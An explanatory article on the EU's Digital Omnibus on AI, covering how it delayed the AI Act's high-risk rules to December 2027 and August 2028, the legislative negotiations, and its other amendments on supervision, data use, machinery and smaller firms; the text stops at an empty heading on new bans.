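# The Digital Omnibus on AI and how it delayed and amended the EU AI Act

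## The AI Act and the proposal to amend it

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a European Union law that postpones and amends parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, altered the proposal considerably and adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. Both the proposal and the law are commonly called the AI omnibus. Its most consequential change is to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which make up most of the AI Act, from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

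### How the AI Act is built

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state and also binds companies elsewhere that place AI on the EU market. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity, as a bank or an employer might. Their duties depend on the risk of the use. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, pose so little risk that the Act imposes almost no duties.

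The Act bans a few practices altogether. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Eight of these bans were in the original Act. The AI omnibus added the ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

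High-risk systems are legal only if they meet a long list of requirements. A system can qualify as high-risk by two routes, each named after an annex to the Act. Annex III lists uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, border management and justice. For example, it covers software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Employers rely on this software to decide whom to interview, and an applicant it wrongly ranks low may never find out why. If a system works in one of these areas but performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, its provider may conclude that it is not high-risk. Under the original Act, the provider must still register the system in an EU database.

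Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside body to check the product before sale. For example, an AI system that uses a camera to stop a lift's doors when somebody is standing between them falls under Annex I as a safety component, because people could get hurt if it fails.

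Some disclosure duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter because they have too many uses to be classified by use. Their providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible source of "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents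 and keep the model secure. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers, while national authorities handle most other supervision under the Act.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

The AI omnibus is largely a dispute about when these duties should begin. Before it sells a high-risk system, a provider must:

- run a risk management process over the system's whole life, to find foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them;
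- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation from which an authority can judge whether the system complies;
- build in automatic logging of events;
- give deployers instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limits;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it, override it and stop it;
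- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- operate a quality management system;
- complete a conformity assessment, the check that all of this is in place, then sign a declaration and affix the CE mark that buyers know from toys and kettles.

An Annex III system must generally also be registered in the EU database. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the banned practices, the ceiling is €35 million or 7%. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts.

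For most Annex III systems, including the CV sorter, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An Annex I system follows the procedure that the product law already requires, so the outside body that examines the lift also examines its AI.

The requirements are broad. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it does not specify how many qualified applicants a CV sorter may wrongly reject or how to count them. Harmonised standards supply this detail. At the Commission's request, committees of the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft technical specifications for each requirement that set out what to measure, how to test it and what to record. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must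 assume the system meets the legal requirement the standard covers unless they have evidence against it.

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, but a provider that does not use one must work out its own metrics and thresholds and persuade an authority that they satisfy the law. For some biometric systems, if no harmonised standard exists, the provider cannot assess itself and must go to an outside body. The lateness of the standards therefore became the main ground for postponing the rules.

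### The original timetable

The EU legislators gave companies and authorities up to three years to prepare, with the rules taking effect in stages.

| Date | What began, or was due to begin, under the original Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, as yet without duties for companies |
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans; the duty of providers and deployers to ensure "AI literacy", meaning that their staff understand the AI they work with |
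| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; the rules on supervisory authorities and most of those on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including the requirements for Annex III systems and the transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The requirements for Annex I systems |

When the Commission made its proposal in November 2025, the bans had applied for nine months and the duties for general-purpose models for three. The first high-risk requirements were due to apply eight and a half months later.

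### The package of 19 November 2025

In EU lawmaking, an omnibus is a proposal, or a package of proposals, that amends several existing laws at once. It has no special legal status. The Commission proposes it, and Parliament and the Council each settle a position. Their negotiators then work out a common text in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues, and both institutions vote on it. The format has become common only recently. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten omnibus packages to make Europe more competitive, in areas including agriculture, chemicals and defence. That count comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement of June 2026 that the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished.

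The digital package was the seventh omnibus package, so it is also called Omnibus VII. It contained the AI omnibus and a companion omnibus on data protection, data and cybersecurity rules. Parliament also counts a third proposal, on digital "business wallets" for companies, while the Council refers to two regulations.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) records 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized companies. The Commission concluded that missing standards and delays in naming national authorities and outside assessment bodies jeopardised the high-risk rules. It proposed to start those rules only once standards or other support tools were available.

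The rest of the proposal consisted of smaller changes, not all of which survived the negotiations. The Commission wanted to extend some of the concessions for small and medium-sized companies, such as simpler technical documentation, to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown that category but are not yet large. It also wanted to remove companies' AI literacy duty and have the Commission and the member states promote AI literacy instead. Providers who had concluded that their system in an Annex III area was not high-risk would no longer have to register it. Providers and deployers of any AI system would be allowed to process special categories of personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The AI Office, rather than national authorities, would supervise many systems built on general-purpose models.

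The companion omnibus is still a proposal. It would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and the rules on cookies, and would merge five data laws into two. The Commission also wanted to create a single EU portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents and to narrow the definition of personal data. The narrower definition would have made it easier to train AI on data in which a company has replaced names with codes. The member states rejected both ideas in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, and would keep the existing definition and have national reporting portals (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They do want to let companies train AI on personal data without consent if the company has a "legitimate interest", though people would have a right to object, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger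 Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

### From proposal to law

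Parliament and the Council gave the AI omnibus priority because, unless a new law was in force by 2 August 2026, the requirements for Annex III systems would start to apply that day as originally written. It therefore moved much faster than the other half of the package.

The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update*. Parliament followed on 26 March with amendments that included fixed dates for the high-risk rules and a ban on "nudifier" apps. The vote was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

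The trilogue of 28 April ended after 12 hours without a deal, although both institutions wanted a delay and a quick agreement had looked likely. The negotiators could not agree whether AI built into products should remain under the AI Act or come under the safety laws for those products. They later settled the dispute with a special rule for machinery. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) quoted an official from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, as confirming the failure. The institutions had about three months left to reach a deal, hold two formal votes, sign the law and publish it in all the EU's official languages.

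The negotiators reached a provisional agreement at the next attempt, in the early hours of 7 May, after another nine hours of talks. Reuters (2026) described it as a watering-down of the AI Act. The member states' ambassadors approved the agreement on 13 May, and Parliament's two responsible committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026).

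The full Parliament voted on 16 June, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Support fell to 65% of those voting, from 89% in March. Opposition grew by only a dozen votes, and abstentions account for nearly all of the lost support. In March Parliament voted on its own amendments, and in June on the compromise with the governments, so the drop does not simply measure a change of mind about postponement.

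The Council adopted the law on 29 June in Luxembourg, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers. Any formation of the Council may adopt a text once the ambassadors have cleared it. The final act is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

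That left six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Until the deal in May, providers and deployers of Annex III systems had no firm assurance that the date would move, and even afterwards cautious advisers did not treat the delay as settled. As late as 30 June, *The Digital AI Omnibus* (Angene, 2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, advised organisations that use AI in employment to keep preparing for the original deadline. Companies that had followed the 2024 timetable had by then paid for much of the work, while those that had counted on a postponement got it only days before the deadline. The transparency duties and most of the Act's other remaining provisions still began to apply on 2 August, though providers of generative systems already on the market had a few more months to start marking their output.

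## How the high-risk obligations were postponed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to a further Commission decision, instead of simply setting later dates. The Commission would take that decision once "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These measures could include harmonised standards, the Commission's own guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. The proposal did not define "adequate", so the Commission would have had wide discretion over the date.

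After the decision, providers of Annex III systems would have had 6 months to comply and providers of Annex I systems 12. The proposal also set latest dates, in case the decision came late or never. The rules would therefore have started on the earlier of two dates:

- for Annex III systems, 6 months after the decision or 2 December 2027;
- for Annex I systems, 12 months after the decision or 2 August 2028.

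If the Commission had taken its decision on 1 January 2027, the requirements would have applied from 1 July 2027 to CV sorters and other Annex III systems, and from 1 January 2028 to AI in lifts and other Annex I products. A decision on or after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to Annex III systems, nor one on or after 2 August 2027 to Annex I systems, because the requirements would have applied by their latest dates anyway.

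### Why the law has fixed dates

Parliament and the Council kept the two latest start dates but dropped the decision on whether the standards were ready. The adopted *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) applies the rules to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months, whether or not the standards are ready.

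Parliament and the Council justify the later dates in the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, by citing the same delays to standards, guidance and national authorities as the Commission. Companies can plan for fixed dates. Under the Commission's mechanism, a company planning to launch a hiring tool in autumn 2027 could not have known at the start of that year whether the requirements would apply by then. The draft opinion of Parliament's legal affairs committee had already put certainty before flexibility, according to *The Digital Omnibus isn’t a way to just buy time*, a commentary by the compliance training company VinciWorks.

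The fixed dates provide certainty, but they prevent the rules from starting early. In the example above, the rules start five months later for Annex III systems and seven months later for Annex I systems than they would have under the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council chose the longest delay that the proposal allowed. This probably made little difference in practice, because most of the standards were still missing in autumn 2026 and only a decision before June 2027 could have brought the Annex III date forward.

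The fixed dates also shift more of the risk of late standards to providers. Under the proposal, late standards would have postponed the rules, up to a final date. Now providers must comply from the fixed dates even if the standards aren't ready. Under a recital, the Commission should have standards and other support in place "in due time", but the law contains no fallback if they are late.

### What moved and what did not

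| Rule | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking, for generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
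| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 2 August 2027 |

The high-risk rules make up Chapter III of the AI Act, and the Digital Omnibus postpones the first three of the chapter's five sections. Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk. Section 2 sets the requirements for those systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. Section 3 sets out the duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Employers' duties are therefore postponed too, including the duties to have a competent person oversee a CV sorter and to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. The only provision in these sections that is not postponed is Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on what counts as high-risk.

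Section 4, on national authorities and assessment bodies, has applied since August 2025. The law did not postpone Section 5, on standards, conformity assessment and registration, but Section 5 has little practical effect until Section 1 applies, because Section 1 sets out which systems are covered.

Most of the original timetable outside Chapter III stayed the same. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the extra time but that, from August, they still had to tell customers who were dealing with a chatbot.

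The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models also began that day, a year after the providers' duties took effect. The Commission could now demand information from providers, evaluate their models and fine them. In November 2026, the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement activities (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

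Providers of generative systems got a shorter delay for marking AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed six more months, but the final law allowed four, which ended on 2 December 2026.

The legislators postponed the deadline for regulatory sandboxes, which the Commission had left unchanged. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The original Act required member states to have one running by the day the Annex III rules began. Member states now have an extra year, but the Annex III rules were postponed for longer, so companies should have at least four months in a sandbox before those rules start.

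### Systems already on the market

The start date also determines which systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system on the market before the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The original Act set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026 for this exemption. The Omnibus ties the cut-off to the new start dates, as the Commission had proposed, so it is now 16 months later for Annex III systems and two years later for Annex I systems.

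According to Recital 39, the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027 and never redesigns it. The company may keep selling it in 2035 without a conformity assessment, because it lawfully sold one copy before 2 December 2027. Employers who use the tool have no duties under the high-risk rules either. A competitor that launches an identical tool on 3 December 2027 must meet every requirement. The Act's bans apply to both companies throughout.

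If the first company significantly changes the design after 2 December 2027, it must comply in full. It is unclear how large the change must be. A recital of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, but an exempt tool has never had that assessment. The Commission announced guidelines on substantial modification alongside its proposal, and they will matter a lot because most software companies update their products all the time. Until the threshold is clear, the exemption gives them a reason to keep updates small.

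Providers and deployers of existing high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. If the company in the example had built its tool for public employment services, its exemption would end on that day. The legislators kept this date when they postponed the high-risk obligations, so the transition for existing Annex III systems in the public sector shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

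### How late the standards and the authorities were

CEN and CENELEC planned to publish the standards in 2025, but the date slipped to mid-2026 at the earliest. Tübingen researchers Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that this left providers little or no time before August.

Providers were waiting for standards that would settle questions such as how to measure accuracy for individual people. Developers can usually train many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, so one CV sorter may reject an applicant whom another would have invited. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for the whole dataset, but the Act does not prescribe a metric. They suggest training several comparable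 models and measuring how often the models disagree about the same person. A provider could do this without waiting for a standard, but could not be sure that an authority would accept the result.

The first harmonised standard came eleven weeks after the original deadline. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The standard covers how a provider organises and checks its work, but does not specify how accurate a CV sorter must be.

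On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the committees develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Governments were also late in setting up the national authorities that enforce the Act. The rules on these authorities had applied since August 2025, yet in July 2026 the amending law still cited delays in setting them up as a reason for postponement. The policy analyst Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers this the more serious failure, because standards are voluntary but the Act cannot work without authorities to enforce it. If she is right, the member states gave themselves extra time in the Council for a problem they had partly caused.

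Outside assessment bodies are another bottleneck, mainly for Annex I systems. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that few of them can assess a product under both the AI Act and the relevant product law. Bodies that already work under the product laws have until late January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, only about six months before the Annex I rules begin. Some of the Commission's guidance will also come late, such as its guidance on monitoring systems after sale, which is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin.

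All this made August 2026 a poor start date for the high-risk obligations, but it is a weaker argument for a 16-month delay in particular, because nobody could promise that the standards would be finished by the end of it.

### Objections to the delay

Critics objected to the delay from the first day. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier. Verdict, a technology news site, warned that the delay could put speed to market ahead of people's rights.

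The people whom high-risk systems assess have the most to lose from the delay. Until December 2027, a job applicant ranked low by a CV-sorting system cannot rely on the Act to ensure that the provider has checked its training data for bias. Defenders of the delay can reply that the requirements would have achieved little without standards or authorities, which is a fair point about countries that had no authority in place. They can also argue that data protection and anti-discrimination law still protect the applicant. But an applicant who never learns why she was rejected will find it hard to bring a discrimination claim, whereas the Act obliges the provider to look for bias before anyone uses the system.

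Companies that had prepared for August 2026 complain that their competitors can now put off the same testing and documentation, or avoid it altogether if their products qualify for the exemption. Most of that work will still be useful in December 2027, though companies that finished before the standards appeared might have had to redo some of it even without the delay.

Before the law was final, Soares (2026) criticised the exemption in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, arguing that later rules without retroactive effect could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside oversight. Every Annex III system that comes onto the market between August 2026 and December 2027 can now be exempt too. The 2030 deadline for public authorities limits the problem in policing, border control and welfare, where the state is the main user. Private employers and banks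 have no such deadline, so their existing systems could stay exempt for as long as the providers avoid significant changes.

Another worry is that the obligations will be postponed again. If the standards are still incomplete in autumn 2027, companies can make the same case for postponement that succeeded in 2026. In a recital, Parliament and the Council call on the Commission to have its support measures ready in time to avoid further delays. But the original Act also had fixed dates, and a recital cannot stop a later legislature from changing the new ones. Uuk reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement.

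Raposo objects that the law only gained time. She thinks the original Act regulates too much and that its problems lie mainly in its design. The standards are meant to work across fields such as healthcare, policing and education, but she thinks a standard that suits one field may be almost meaningless in another. A provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that campaigns for more equal access to policymakers, also sees the law as gaining time, and says the test is whether Brussels uses that time to make the Act work for those with fewer resources.

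The quality management standard appeared seven weeks after Raposo's essay, so CEN and CENELEC have made some use of the extra time. Her objection to standards that span many sectors still stands. Companies in different industries can organise their quality checks in much the same way, but an error rate that is tolerable in software that sorts CVs may be unacceptable in software that looks for tumours.

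## What else the law changed

The AI omnibus amends the AI Act in 43 points, only a few of which set the new dates. Others ease several duties, give the AI Office more systems to supervise, largely remove machinery from the Act and add two bans. The Commission proposed the lighter duties and the AI Office's wider role, though Parliament and the Council altered them. The machinery rule and the bans were not in the Commission's proposal.

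| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy | Providers and deployers must ensure a sufficient level | The Commission and member states encourage them to do so | Providers and deployers must take measures to support it |
| Systems in Annex III areas that the provider judges not high-risk | Registration in the EU database | No registration | Registration with a shorter entry |
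| Special categories of personal data, to detect and correct bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Providers and deployers of all systems and models, if necessary | Providers and deployers of all systems and models, if strictly necessary |
| Systems built on a company's own general-purpose model | The AI Office may supervise them | Only the AI Office supervises them | Only the AI Office, with more exceptions |
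| Small mid-caps | No concessions | Several of the concessions for smaller companies | The same, except on fines for banned practices |
| AI in machinery | The Act applies directly | Unchanged | AI requirements move to the machinery law |
| AI in other Annex I products, such as lifts | The Act applies alongside the product law | Unchanged | The Commission can limit overlapping requirements |
| Sexual images without consent; child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No ban | Banned since 2 December 2026 |

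### Duties the Commission wanted to cut

The EU's data protection authorities opposed several of the cuts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed simplification in general, but warned against lowering the protection of fundamental rights and asked for as little delay as possible. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they doubted that a movable start date was compatible with legal certainty.

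The AI literacy duty had applied since February 2025 to every provider and deployer, whatever their size or use of AI. The Commission argued that one rule could not suit all of them and that the duty burdened small firms in particular. The data protection authorities replied that public programmes should complement the companies' own duty, not replace it.

The final law keeps companies' AI literacy duty in a weaker form. They must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An authority can still object if an employer has done nothing, but it will find it hard to object to a short course that taught staff little. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

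The dispute over registration concerned systems that fall in Annex III areas but that their providers judge not to be high-risk, such as software that converts CVs into a common format. The Commission considered registering them a disproportionate burden. Without registration, providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request.

The data protection authorities feared that providers would claim the exemption without good reason, to escape public scrutiny. Reed Smith notes that they also considered the savings marginal. They had a practical point too, since an authority is unlikely to ask for the file on a system it does not know about.

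Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement, but the entry no longer includes the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk or the list of member states where the system is available. The entry must still name the legal condition on which the provider relies. A rejected applicant can therefore learn that a provider has claimed an exemption and which kind, but only an authority can demand the provider's reasoning.

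The third cut was to safeguards for personal data. To check whether a CV sorter ranks one ethnic group lower than others, a company has to know which applicants belong to that group, but the GDPR normally bars companies from processing such data. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission wanted to extend it to deployers and to providers of all other systems and models, and to lower the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

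The authorities supported the wider exception in principle, according to the law firm Matheson's note *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*. But they wanted to restore the word "strictly" and limit the exception to cases where the bias could do sufficiently serious harm.

They got the first of these requests in full and the second in part. For the newly included companies, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Parliament and the Council cite scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can exclude some groups from public services. "Negative impact on fundamental rights" is broad, so the limit is probably looser than the authorities intended.

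The other safeguards are strict. A company must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must then pseudonymise any personal data it uses, restrict and log access to them, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must also record why it needed them.

The original Act placed this exception among the requirements for high-risk systems, so it would have been postponed with them. The AI omnibus moves it to the Act's opening chapter, which already applies, so providers can use it now to prepare for December 2027. Companies outside the high-risk rules may also use it to test for bias, but the new article does not require them to run such tests.

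### The AI Office as supervisor

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI omnibus makes the Office the only authority for providers of such systems, including cases where two companies in the same group developed the model and the system. It does the same for providers of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

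If the developer of a large language model sells a CV sorter built on that model, the AI Office supervises the developer, while a national authority supervises the employers who use the tool. If a start-up licenses the same model and builds its own CV sorter, a national authority supervises the start-up.

The Commission argued that companies would deal with one regulator instead of many and that the AI Office could combine its checks on models and systems. Member states also struggle to hire enough specialists. The data protection authorities saw benefits in centralisation, but Reed Smith reports that they questioned whether national authorities could still act independently.

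Parliament and the Council left more systems with the national authorities than the Commission had proposed. The proposal left them only AI related to Annex I products. The law also leaves them AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. None of these categories includes AI within very large platforms.

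A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months, saying whether it intends to act and, if not, why. It must also notify the national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market. But the national authority cannot force the Office to open a case, which partly supports the concern about independence.

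The data protection authorities had mixed success on two other points. The law requires data protection authorities to be involved when companies use the AI Office's planned EU-wide sandbox to test systems that process personal data. The EDPS had also asked for the law's articles to explicitly exempt AI that the EU institutions use, but the exemption appears only in a recital. However, the existing article that makes the EDPS the institutions' supervisor remains in force.

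The Commission had planned to define the AI Office's enforcement powers later, in an implementing act of its own. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the supervisor would in effect have written its own powers. Parliament and the Council put them into the law instead. The AI Office may:

- demand information, and order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how it works;
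- enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a national court's permission where national law requires it;
- make a company's promises to comply legally binding;
- fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act;
- impose periodic penalties, which accumulate daily until the company cooperates or complies.

The Omnibus left the Act's maximum fines unchanged. For breaches other than the banned practices, national authorities can fine up to the Act's ceiling only when the duty is on a specific list, but the AI Office can do so for any duty, including AI literacy.

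Periodic penalties may reach 5% of a company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, which seems to mean 5% of a daily average in either case. On that reading, a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for every day it refuses an inspection. Companies can challenge both kinds of penalty before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase them.

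The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its new supervisory tasks and the EU-wide sandbox, of which 15 could be filled by moving existing staff and 38 would be additional. According to the proposal's financial statement, the staff would have to examine training data and, if necessary, source code, follow up serious incidents, handle complaints and impose penalties. The final law contains no staffing figure and makes its commitment to "adequate resources" subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the AI Office's capacity to use its powers will depend on later budgets.

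The AI omnibus also changes the status of codes of practice, which set out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission proposed giving up this power, and the legislators agreed. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the providers' duties and publishes the result.

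Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate to show that they comply but, unlike a harmonised standard, following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. If the Commission finds one of the separate codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content inadequate, it can still impose common rules.

### Relief for smaller companies

Small mid-caps are companies with fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They may now use the simplified technical documentation form that the original Act provided for small and medium-sized companies, and assessment bodies must accept it. They may also scale their quality management to their size, and they get priority access to the AI Office's sandbox.

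Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches, their ceiling is now the lower of the fixed sum and the share of turnover, as it already was for small and medium-sized companies. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The Commission wanted to apply the same rule to the banned practices, but the final law does not, so this company could still be fined up to €35 million for using a banned system.

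The original Act let microenterprises, the smallest firms, use a simplified quality management system. The AI omnibus extends this to all small and medium-sized companies that are independent of larger groups.

Some amendments add duties. A company that adapts another firm's AI system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of the adapted system, and the original supplier must cooperate with it. The law now specifies that cooperation includes providing technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. A supplier that refuses now risks a fine. Suppliers can avoid the duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one, so a small company should read the terms before it builds on someone else's product.

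### Safety components, machinery and other products

AI in a lift or a medical device can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". The original definition covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not explain what a safety function was. The Commission left the definition unchanged, but Parliament and the Council feared that it would cover too many harmless systems.

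Under the new definition, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This excludes systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety, such as software that predicts where a lift should wait to save passengers time. The camera system that stops the lift's doors is still covered.

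A system still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. The waiting-time software, for example, would count if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. The change therefore mainly gives manufacturers clarity about systems that cannot hurt anyone.

The legislators had more trouble deciding which law should govern AI in products. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, alongside the product law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the Commission must work the Act's requirements into the rules for each sector.

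Parliament wanted to move product laws from Section A to Section B, and the Council resisted. The talks on 28 April broke down over this at about 2 a.m., according to MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi, cited in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

The argument for the move was that manufacturers would follow one set of rules instead of two. The argument against it was that the Commission would have had to write AI requirements for each product sector, and a gap in any of them would have left users less protected.

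The compromise in May moved only machinery. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's rules for Annex I systems begin. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

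A manufacturer of industrial robots should therefore face much the same technical requirements as before, but in a single law. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the deal removed machinery "largely from the law's scope".

The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems ("deployers") to take steps such as assigning a competent person to oversee them. These duties no longer apply to AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine, and the Commission does not have to copy them into the machinery rules. If the Commission misses its deadline, factory workers will have to rely on the machinery law's general safety requirements.

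The other products in Section A stay there, but the Commission has a new power to reduce overlaps. By 2 August 2027 it must specify which of the AI Act's requirements can be limited because a product law already provides equal or better protection. The overall level of protection may not fall, and either Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's rules.

It is unclear how much duplication there is to cut. One recital refers to minimising it, but according to another, the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". If the second is right, the Commission will find few requirements to limit. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can fit AI checks into the risk and quality management they already carry out.

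Manufacturers of Section A products also gain a right to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions outside a sandbox before sale. The original Act gave this right only to providers of Annex III systems. For cars and other Section B products, each member state can decide whether to allow such tests.

### The new bans

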